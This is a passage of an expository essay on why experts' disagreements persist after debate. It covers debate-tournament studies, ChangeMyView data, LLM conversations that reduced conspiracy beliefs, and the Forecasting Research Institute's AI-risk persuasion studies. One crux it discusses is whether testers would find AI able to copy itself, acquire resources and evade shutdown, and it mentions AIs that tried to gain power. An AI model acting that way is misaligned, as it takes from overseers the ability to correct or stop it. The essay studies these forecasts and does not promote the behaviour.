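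Part of the cause was that, while preparing, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44% of the gap in confidence, but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. The debaters knew they had been looking mainly for arguments on one side, yet they didn't fully allow for it when they judged how strong the case was. The effect also varied a lot between motions. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the factual gap was about three times the average, while on several others it was close to zero, so the average is a poor guide to any particular dispute.

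### The cost of conceding

Debaters may not admit it when they think an opponent has made a good point. In Slate Star Codex's *Against Interminable Arguments*, Scott Alexander distinguishes discussions he joins because he wants to from arguments he joins because he feels forced to, such as when someone has mocked his friends' views in front of an audience. In a forced argument, he is much less likely to change his view or admit that the question is complicated, because that would defeat his purpose in replying. He has often seen terrible public discussions become productive once the participants moved to private email.

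Experts may also overestimate how much conceding would damage their reputations. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, surveyed 281 published scientists about what happens when other researchers repeat a study and fail to get the same result. The scientists overestimated how much this would damage the original researcher's reputation. Admitting the mistake also did less damage than refusing to. The cases were imagined, however, and conceding to a rival during a debate may be more embarrassing than accepting a failed replication.

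Economists have studied holding out as a war of attrition, a contest in which continuing hurts both sides and the first to give up loses. In *A Conversational War of Attrition*, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar (2017) analyse two jurors who have different private evidence and must agree on a verdict. One worries more about acquitting the guilty and the other about convicting the innocent. They take turns voting until they agree, and every extra round takes up both jurors' time. Each can learn from the other's holding out, because a juror with weak evidence would have given up sooner. Anna helped Ben in the same way in the earlier example, by repeating her probability of 1/2.

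Whether a juror who concedes has been convinced depends on how biased the jurors are and how much they mind delay. A very biased or very patient juror is "intransigent". He wants to beat any opponent who is about to give up, and if he gives up first, he still thinks the verdict is wrong. A less biased or less patient juror is "ambivalent". He would rather lose to an opponent with very strong evidence, so when he concedes, he has been convinced.

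Some bias can improve the verdict. If both jurors are ambivalent and one becomes slightly more biased, the other holds out longer, and they make fewer wrongful convictions and fewer wrongful acquittals. But if the other juror is intransigent, he gives in sooner, and one kind of mistake becomes more common. Two stubborn debaters may therefore serve a third party well, provided each could still be convinced.

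Unlike the jurors, experts don't have to agree in the end. When an academic debate takes too much effort, either side can stop without conceding, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did.

### Leaving the other side to do the work

Debaters can get stuck even if they have no audience and want the truth. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, García and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could happen in a model where two people want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds.

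Suppose the debate is about whether a drug lowers blood pressure, whether it prevents strokes, and whether it is worth its price. Each debater starts with one of the eight possible sets of yes-or-no answers, chosen at random, and an argument rules some sets out. Priya thinks the drug lowers blood pressure and prevents strokes but isn't worth its price. Someone then proves that if it prevents strokes, it must be worth its price. Priya has to change at least one answer, and she changes as few as she can. She could decide that the drug is worth its price or that it doesn't prevent strokes, but the argument doesn't determine which. She may give up a true belief, so her reluctance to change her mind is partly reasonable.

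At the end, each debater's payoff is

w × (number of true beliefs) − (number of changes of mind),

where w measures how much she cares about truth. If w is 4, gaining one true belief is worth up to four changes of mind.

When neither debater accepts invalid arguments, the two usually find the truth most effectively if both argue against themselves. Each looks for arguments that start from things she believes and lead to conclusions she rejects, so she keeps refuting her own position. This is a burden for her, but it helps her opponent by ruling out false positions. If one debater does this, the other may be better off choosing arguments that seldom force him to change his mind and letting her rule out most of the false positions. Handfield and colleagues compare this to a standard problem in game theory about two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but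 would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

If both debaters care little about truth, neither argues, and on average half of their beliefs are true, just as when they started. Handfield and colleagues call this an agreement to disagree. This outcome becomes more common if the debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, because debating may then lead them away from the truth.

Caring more about truth usually helps, but within a certain range it makes the debaters' beliefs less accurate. No single strategy is best in that range, so each debater varies her strategy unpredictably, as people do in rock, paper, scissors. This is stable only if each debater's mix of strategies leaves the other with no reason to prefer one of his options over another. The more he values truth, the more often she has to use strategies that make it harder for him to find, because otherwise he would no longer be indifferent.

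Handfield and colleagues didn't test the model on real debates. The model treats beliefs as all-or-nothing and arguments as proofs, whereas most expert disputes depend on evidence that makes a claim somewhat more or less likely. Its prediction that debates should go better when people volunteer arguments against their own views is still useful, but few adversarial debates give people any reason to do so.

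### Do people believe their own reasons?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that defeating someone's arguments would change her mind, even if she were completely honest about the result. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he said that people "believe the reasons because they believe in the conclusion". He thought the conclusion usually comes first, often from people they love and trust, even though they feel that the reasons did when they explain their views. The conclusion therefore survives when the reasons fail.

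His best evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross. People tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and those who heard that they had done well came to think of themselves as more empathetic. The experimenters then told them there had been a mix-up and the feedback meant nothing, but they kept their higher opinion of themselves.

Kahneman also used himself as an example. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he had relied on studies of behavioural priming, including one in which people prompted to think about old age walked more slowly. After other researchers discredited much of this work, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he couldn't name any important opinion he had changed as a result.

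This example is weaker than it seems. The people in Ross's experiments had lost their only reason for thinking better of themselves, so they should have gone back to their earlier opinion. Kahneman had decades of other research supporting his view of the mind, so losing one line of evidence might reasonably have changed it very little, just as a historian with twenty independent arguments can lose one and still hold much the same view. Someone makes a mistake only if her belief falls by less than the lost argument had added to it, and hardly anyone keeps track of that amount.

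Kahneman said he had seen another obstacle in himself and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in an effect they were studying, so they agreed which results would count against each of them and ran the experiments. Each time, the loser found an explanation within minutes. Kahneman joked that losing seemed to add 15 points to a person's IQ. He thought people find it hard to foresee how their theory could accommodate an unwelcome result, but much easier once they know the result and can reason backwards. He still preferred joint experiments to published exchanges, where he said critics attack their opponent's weakest argument and hardly anyone concedes anything.

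If reasons mostly follow conclusions, it is puzzling that people are so good at producing them. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. Searching for arguments on only one side helps someone win over a listener, even though it is a serious flaw in someone trying to find the truth alone. On this theory, people persuade themselves as a side effect of collecting arguments to persuade others.

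The psychologists William von Hippel and Robert Trivers think that self-persuasion is useful in its own right, because people who believe what they say are more convincing. The debating competitions offer slight support for this, since debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored a little higher, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Schwardmann and colleagues point out that their data can't distinguish between the two theories.

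Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that groups can reason well even if their members are biased, because members check each other's arguments more strictly than their own. Results from a card puzzle support this. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side? The answer is A and 7, though many people choose A and 4. According to *Due deference to denialism*, an article about why people reject scientific findings, only about 10% of people solve such puzzles alone, but about 70% do so after discussing their reasons in a group.

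Discussion seems to help with harder tasks too. *Thinking together*, which reports an experiment on recognising fake news, lists earlier studies in which discussion improved lie detection, medical diagnoses and forecasts of political and economic events. But when Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, asked 239 students, alone or in groups, to judge whether arguments were logically valid, the results were mixed. Groups did better overall, but they were not significantly better at judging the invalid arguments, which is the main thing experts who debate each other need help with.

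The card puzzle also differs from an expert debate in that anyone who sees why the 7 matters can prove it to the others in a sentence. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* describes research suggesting that one person can win over a mistaken majority when the group shares a way to prove which answer is right. Experts who have argued for years usually have no such proof, or they would have used it. People solving a puzzle together also share a goal, whereas opponents in a debate want to defeat each other. These differences may explain why discussion corrected mistakes in the puzzle groups but left the debaters' biases in place.

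Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, disputes part of the theory. He agrees that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition. He allows that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks people then began using it to reflect on important decisions. If he is right, an expert may be able to examine her own view fairly when she isn't defending it.

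### Do longer exchanges help?

If arguing entrenches people, long arguments could be worse than short ones. ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, provides a large record of attempts to persuade people. Users post an opinion with their reasons for it and invite others to challenge it, so they are more willing to be persuaded than most people in a public debate. They award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes their view.

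Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, studied discussions from the forum's first two and a half years. They counted how many times a challenger replied in an exchange with only the original poster. Some back-and-forth went with a higher chance of winning a delta, but the chance then fell sharply. At five replies, only about 1 challenger in 3,000 succeeded. At six or more, none of 129 did. (The second result adds little by itself, because even a success rate of 2% would produce no successes in 129 attempts about 7% of the time.)

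Selection could explain why long exchanges tend to fail, and Tan and colleagues don't claim that length causes the failure. Suppose 1,000 posters each argue with one challenger. Of these posters, 200 are open-minded, and each reply has a 50% chance of persuading an open-minded poster who is still unconvinced. The other 800 will never change their minds. An exchange ends as soon as the poster is persuaded, and nobody gives up early.

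The first reply persuades 100 of the 1,000 people, or 10%. By the sixth reply, only about 6 of the roughly 806 people left are open-minded, and the reply persuades 3 of them, or 0.4% of everyone left. The success rate has fallen by 96%, even though the sixth reply works as well as the first on open-minded people. Selection could also explain the early increase, since posters who answer are probably more interested than those who don't.

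The forum's data therefore don't show whether a challenger should stop after four replies. They do suggest that an exchange that has already run long is unlikely to end in agreement. Hundreds of pages of argument may be a reason two people failed to persuade each other, or a sign that they were never going to.

Other patterns on the forum suggest that new arguments matter more than persistence. The more people challenged a post, the more likely the poster was to change his view, though each extra challenger added less. Several people replying in the same thread tended to discuss the same argument, and they were less likely to change the poster's view than one person who wrote the same number of replies.

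It is also hard to tell in advance who will be stubborn. Tan and colleagues trained a model to predict from the original post whether its author would award a delta. It scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a small pilot study, people did no better than chance at a version of the task.

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) used language models to label the tactics in replies from Tan and colleagues' data, then tested which tactics were associated with earning a delta. Conceding points and offering compromises had the strongest link with success, followed by showing empathy. Deflecting, which included changing the subject, had the strongest link with failure. Attacking the poster's assumptions and arguments was also linked with failure, as was relying on logic and evidence, though more weakly.

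The finding about deflection fits the idea that debates fail when people shift ground, but deflection was rare, and the category also included dismissing the other person's views. How a discussion is going may also affect people's tactics. A challenger is more likely to concede a point to someone who is being reasonable, and that person may have been more willing to change his mind anyway. Freeborn and colleagues add that people checked few of the labels, and that the models may have counted replies that merely mentioned evidence along with those that used it well. The result therefore gives experts little reason to leave out evidence, though it suggests they can concede a point without losing the argument.

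### Short conversations that changed beliefs

Some people change their minds when they hear good evidence, even about beliefs thought to be immovable. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. Each person then had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue against that belief using facts and evidence.

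Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell from about 85 to 75 on a 100-point scale. If we read these ratings as probabilities, the conversation roughly halved the odds people gave the theories. Confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5 points. An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers had found that such reductions could last.

People might have been more willing to back down because they were talking to a machine, which couldn't gloat or think less of them. To test this, Boissin and colleagues told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. What participants were told made no significant difference. Of those told they had an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, and 21% suspected an AI. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people, and that a human who could produce the same facts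 as calmly might do equally well.

The experiment had no comparison group that talked about something else, so some of the fall in confidence may have had other causes. The researchers also kept only people who began with at least 50% confidence. Some of them had probably rated their belief unusually high that day and would have given a lower number the second time anyway. After the conversation, the average believer still thought the conspiracy theory was probably true.

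Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Kahneman's claim that people don't change their minds about anything that matters. The conversations differed from a debate in several ways that could explain the results. The participants weren't defending their views in public or trying to convert anyone, and they hadn't spent 15 minutes preparing a case. Their partner responded to the reasons they had given and found all the evidence.

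Most of these people came from an online survey panel and were not experts on the belief they described, so much of what they heard was probably new. Experts usually already know their opponents' main evidence and have replies to it. Some have discussed their disagreements for weeks without changing their views much.

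## When the two sides start from different assumptions

Opponents can remove many of the obstacles described so far by settling on one question, saying how much each argument matters to them, not performing for an audience, and taking the time to understand each other. If they still disagree after that, they may have started from different assumptions that they never debated.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, have explored this possibility by studying disputes about whether AI will destroy humanity. Informed people give very different probabilities for this, so it is easy to see whether a discussion has brought them closer. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who worked on both of the institute's studies, says that people who make decisions about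 such risks rely on forecasts but rarely state them.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists in AI, nuclear war and other dangers made forecasts alongside superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly political and economic ones within the next year or two. The organisers gave everyone an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

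Some results suggest that the groups disagreed about more than AI. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), pointed out that they gave similar forecasts where there was plenty of past data, as with global warming, but differed on things that had never happened, such as an engineered pandemic. According to the institute's post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to do so for biological and nuclear risks. Someone's forecast about AI may therefore partly reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general.

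A simpler possible explanation is that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI before. Alexander suspected this, and he doubted that they could absorb the arguments in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI, admitted that he had been unprepared to defend his view. He had spent so much time among people who shared it that he had almost forgotten that smart people disagreed.

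### A closer look at 22 people

The institute ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. "Catastrophe" meant human extinction, or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

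Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could transform the world this century, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when discussions turned combative.

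The forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 barely converged:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Measured in odds, the concerned group's median forecast was 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Argument probably explains little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Only one of the six gave a reason that a debate seems likely to supply, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

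Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the stalemate. The simplest was that the groups didn't understand each other, so at the end the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said, among other things, that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned group attributed the same arguments to them. The sceptics' account of the concerned group's case was equally recognisable, including the difficulty of controlling advanced AI and the commercial pressure to be careless.

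Someone can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. But the two groups understood each other much better than Hanson and Yudkowsky, who after a month still had not agreed on what Yudkowsky's argument was.

### What a crux is worth

The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they could wait and see who was right. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes, which in this study were mostly events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions that took about ten minutes to answer, and four into questions that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what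 each forecast would have to be if the event didn't happen.

Many events that sounded important were not useful as cruxes, because finding out whether they happened would not change a person's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a page with the study's data, gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her forecast of catastrophe would be 3% whether or not this happened.

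Other events would matter a great deal but will probably never happen. If AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic would raise her forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, but she gave such incidents only about a 0.25% chance.

A good crux needs a reasonable chance of happening and a large effect on the forecast if it does. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. Her forecast will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal her current 25%, because if she expected her forecast to be lower on average after hearing the answer, she should lower it now.

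The value of the answer is the amount of uncertainty that she can expect it to remove. A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability p is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and falls to zero when someone is certain. For the participant in the example, it works out as follows:

| | Chance of this outcome | Her forecast of catastrophe | Her uncertainty |
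|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| The event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.34 bits |
| The event doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.88 bits |

After the answer, her uncertainty will be 0.77 bits on average, so she can expect the answer to remove about 0.04 of her 0.81 bits, or 5%. An infallible oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. The expected reduction is small, even though the event would cut her forecast by three quarters, mainly because the event probably won't happen. If it doesn't, she becomes slightly less certain than before.

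About half of the concerned participants had a question at least this valuable to them, and half of the sceptics had one that would remove nearly 10% of their much smaller uncertainty. But these were each person's own best questions, and the two groups' best questions hardly overlapped. The concerned group cared most about research into controlling AI, while the sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and about AIs that had tried to gain power.

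Both groups also gave weight to their own experts' views. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

### The best shared question

To find questions that would bring opponents together, the researchers examined all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut it down. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

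The researchers worked through the numbers for a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (neither is a real name):

| | Yael | Blake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if testers find them | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

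The researchers combined the two estimates in the first row into a single probability of about 22% and used it to weight the two possible gaps. They concluded that the answer would remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement on average, taking the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. (The weighted average of the gaps in the table is closer to 21.7. The 5.35% comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which the researchers seem to have applied directly to the gap in points.)

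The improvement is so small partly because Yael doesn't expect the answer to move her towards Blake at all. Her two possible forecasts average out to the 22.9% she gives now. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake thinks the tests are less likely to find anything, and Yael would become less worried if they found nothing. A question can close a large gap only if the pair disagree sharply about the answer and the answer would change at least one of their forecasts a lot. Yael and Blake are only 16.5 points apart on how likely the tests are to find something, and Blake's forecast hardly depends on the result.

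Rosenberg and colleagues also describe an imaginary pair with an almost perfect crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely this growth is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Once they know whether it happened, their estimates of the risk will be nearly the same.

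No real question came close to this. The Forecasting Research Institute argues in its summary of the study that people who disagree a lot probably don't have such a question, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This is plausible for people who have argued for a long time, but it isn't always true. Alice and Bob each hold consistent views, and finding their crux would help them now only if they could make more progress by arguing about growth than about extinction.

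The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect the answer to any question to change their minds. Someone who gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will soon give it more than 1%, because her average future forecast would then be higher than her current one. Events before 2030 also provide limited evidence about the seventy years that follow.

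Settling a question can even drive people further apart. The researchers asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Despite this gap, the question was a poor crux because participants disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten thought it would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it made no difference. Some reasoned that AI powerful enough to cause such growth would be dangerous, and others that people must have learned to control it. The two groups could therefore agree completely about economic growth and still disagree about extinction.

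### Agreement about the longer run

The groups agreed much more when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. The median probabilities were:

| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
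| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

Both groups also thought that by 2100 AI would probably be better than humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected the last few tasks to take a very long time to automate, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought robots would lag behind, or that people would decide not to use the most powerful systems.

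This narrowed the dispute, since much of it turned out to be about how soon AI might go badly wrong. But the researchers found the agreement partly by changing the question. The groups' median forecasts of the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 were still 12% and 0.02%. The groups may have been closer on policy, because several sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% risk was high. Similarly, Hanson had thought someone should prepare for a takeoff he considered very unlikely.

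### Did early results favour either side?

In September 2025, the institute checked forecasts on the tournament's shorter-range questions that had been answered. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it happened in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress on AI benchmarks that occurred, while experts had given it 24.6%.

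The experts therefore did better than the superforecasters on AI, though not well. Across all the questions with answers, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. People who were more worried about the long run were not clearly better or worse at predicting the near future.

Fast progress is some evidence for the concerned group's predicted dates, but participants in the 2023 study had said that much of this progress wouldn't change their forecasts of catastrophe. For example, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved certain new mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median would be slightly lower if AI solved them. A sceptic who was badly wrong about what AI can do could therefore reasonably keep almost the same view of the danger.

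### What the study says about ranking and scope

The 2023 study addressed much of the LessWrong commenter's complaint. The organisers fixed the main question and defined it precisely, participants put numbers on what would change their minds, and moderators guided the discussion. The groups still hardly converged, which is evidence against the idea that sorting the arguments and limiting the scope is enough to bring experts' views together.

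The study isn't strong evidence because it had no comparison group that argued without this structure. Without the structure, participants might have moved even less, or might never have found out that they largely disagreed about timing. They also ranked future events rather than each other's arguments, so a sceptic never had to say, for example, how much her forecast would rise if she stopped believing that killing everybody is hard. The organisers had sorted participants into two camps beforehand, which may have encouraged participants to defend a side.

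The participants' statements about what would change their minds may not be reliable either. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if the two deadly AI incidents happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of it. The second figure is lower than their forecast without any incidents. They had also said that new AI policies would make little difference to them, yet several changed their forecasts when governments began to pay attention.

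Changing minds about AI risk may also be unusually hard, because nobody has seen a catastrophe of this kind and we may not know the answer for decades. Experts who run joint studies with their opponents, usually on testable questions, seem to change their minds somewhat more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. These scholars had volunteered to work with an opponent, so they may have been more open-minded than most.

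### Base rates and chains of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues thought much of the remaining disagreement came from broader views about how the world works. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group tended to start from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans got there. Both groups were using base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, but they disagreed about which cases were similar.

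The groups also differed in how much they trusted multi-step theoretical arguments. Sceptics said that extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, and that long series of specific events rarely happen. Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that her own side used the same kind of reasoning in reverse, by listing everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive.

The choice between these approaches can matter more than any individual step. Suppose extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of 70%. The risk is then about 17%. Now suppose instead that survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a probability of 70%. The chance of survival is then about 17%, so the risk is about 83%. Two people could spend months arguing about whether one step should be 65% or 75% without discussing why one of them listed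 things that must go wrong and the other listed things that must go right.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, also traces disagreement about AI to general beliefs about cause and effect. It breaks down arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral claims. It attributes the dispute about extinction mainly to causal claims, especially about whether people can design a complex system to behave as they want or whether its behaviour emerges in ways they can't control.

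### Different priors

In probability terms, the two groups had different priors. Bostrom and colleagues call Aumann's assumption of a shared prior problematic. Without a shared prior, people can update correctly and still disagree, as Ruth and Omar did about the bridge.

Strong enough evidence can nearly remove the disagreement. The study's final median forecasts were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. If both groups accepted evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of catastrophe, the sceptics' forecast should rise to about 11% and the concerned group's to 96%. With a ratio of 10,000, the forecasts should be about 92% and over 99.9%. But few arguments about the future are nearly that strong, and the groups often disagreed about the ratio as well as the prior. One sceptic began the study with a forecast of one in a billion, and would have needed evidence with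 a ratio of about a billion to reach even odds.

Hanson argued in a 2006 paper that people can't defend a disagreement just by saying they have different priors. Suppose two sisters disagree about the risk of a war because one was born with a more cheerful temperament. If the cheerful sister accepts that she could just as easily have been born gloomy, she has no reason to think her prior is more accurate. To keep it, she has to believe that whatever gave her this prior was more likely to produce accurate beliefs than whatever gave her sister hers.

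This would give the two groups something new to discuss. The sceptics might say that superforecasters learned to distrust dramatic predictions by seeing hundreds of them fail. The concerned group might reply that forecasters score well on questions about the next year or two by expecting little change, and so learn the wrong lesson about AI. Some of these claims can be tested, but hardly any of the testable ones are about AI.

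### Judgement that is hard to put into words

People may be unable to explain where their assumptions came from. Many college discussions of thought experiments had convinced a sceptic called Gus that such experiments deserve little trust. He doubted that he and the concerned group would ever agree about this. His conclusion may rest on dozens of clever arguments that turned out to be wrong, but he probably couldn't remember them all, and an opponent who hadn't heard them would have to take his word for it.

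The philosopher Peter van Inwagen described a similar problem in the 1990s. He thought free will was incompatible with determinism, while David Lewis, whom he greatly admired, thought they were compatible. Each knew the other's arguments thoroughly. Van Inwagen was tempted to conclude that he had some insight he couldn't communicate to Lewis. But Lewis could have claimed the same about himself, and neither could have shown that his own insight was the real one.

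Experienced people sometimes know more than they can say. A doctor may correctly sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can identify the symptoms. Her colleagues can check how often she has been right, so they have reason to listen to her even if she can't explain her judgment, but nobody has a comparable record on human extinction or free will.

### Deep disagreement

In "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" (1985), the American philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that some disputes cannot be resolved by argument. He observed that people normally argue against a background of shared beliefs, including beliefs about what counts as a good reason. Two people who disagree about the distance to the next town, for example, can consult a map because both trust maps. In a deep disagreement, the two sides lack the shared assumptions that argument depends on.

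Fogelin's examples of deep disagreement included abortion and hiring quotas for groups that had suffered discrimination. Two people may agree on every biological fact about a fetus and still disagree about whether it has the moral status of a person. Both may be sincere, unbiased and well informed, so better manners or clearer thinking won't help. Fogelin also pointed out that an angry or stubborn dispute isn't necessarily a deep one.

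The philosopher Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that Fogelin had given up too soon, because people often build common ground while they argue, for example by setting aside the disputed principle and looking for something else they both accept. Another philosopher, Richard Feldman, argued in 2005 that two people can resolve even a deep disagreement rationally, because both can suspend judgement if neither can show that the other is wrong. This would be a kind of convergence, though it wouldn't settle whether to permit abortion.

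The AI study fits Fogelin's description only in part. The groups disagreed about what counts as a good reason, since the concerned group gave theoretical arguments more weight. But both used probabilities, both accepted the same definition of catastrophe, and nearly everyone thought the METR question was relevant. The median sceptic would raise her forecast from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the dangerous abilities. This is still far below the concerned group's forecast, but no argument in eight weeks had produced anything close to that tenfold increase. The sceptics said evidence from real systems would change their minds, though they were reluctant to be persuaded by theory.

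People who think they are in a deep disagreement may also stop looking for common ground too early. The researchers learned how similar the groups' thousand-year forecasts were only after a participant suggested the survey.

### What each side ought to do

Philosophers disagree about how people should respond when someone equally intelligent and well informed reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen imagined friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thought both should treat the two answers as about equally likely. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that this gives too little weight to the evidence. If one friend has added up the bill correctly and the other has made a mistake, the first has a better reason for her answer, and she doesn't lose it because someone disagrees.

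Christensen's advice is harder to apply to the study. The final medians, 20% and 0.12%, average about 10%. But averaging the logarithms of the odds, which suits likelihood ratios better, gives about 1.7%. The sceptics would find 10% absurdly high, and the concerned group would have to give up nearly all of its worry to accept 1.7%.

The groups would also have to regard each other as equally reliable, and they mostly didn't. Adam Elga pointed out in 2007 that this is common in disputes about large subjects. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about religion, the value of life and many related questions. Each therefore thinks the other has been wrong about many things, and sees no reason to treat her as equally reliable about abortion. A sceptic who thinks AI safety researchers put too much faith in theory treats their opinions as weak evidence, and the median sceptic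 in the study gave them no weight. A record of accurate predictions could change her mind about whom to trust, but by 2025 neither side had a clear advantage in the tournament.

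## Agreeing in advance on what would decide the question

People who distrust each other's judgement may still agree on what would show that one of them is wrong. Two formats build on this idea. In double crux, two people look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test of their dispute and carry it out together, often with a neutral arbiter. In both, people say which evidence matters to them before they know what it will show.

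### Double crux

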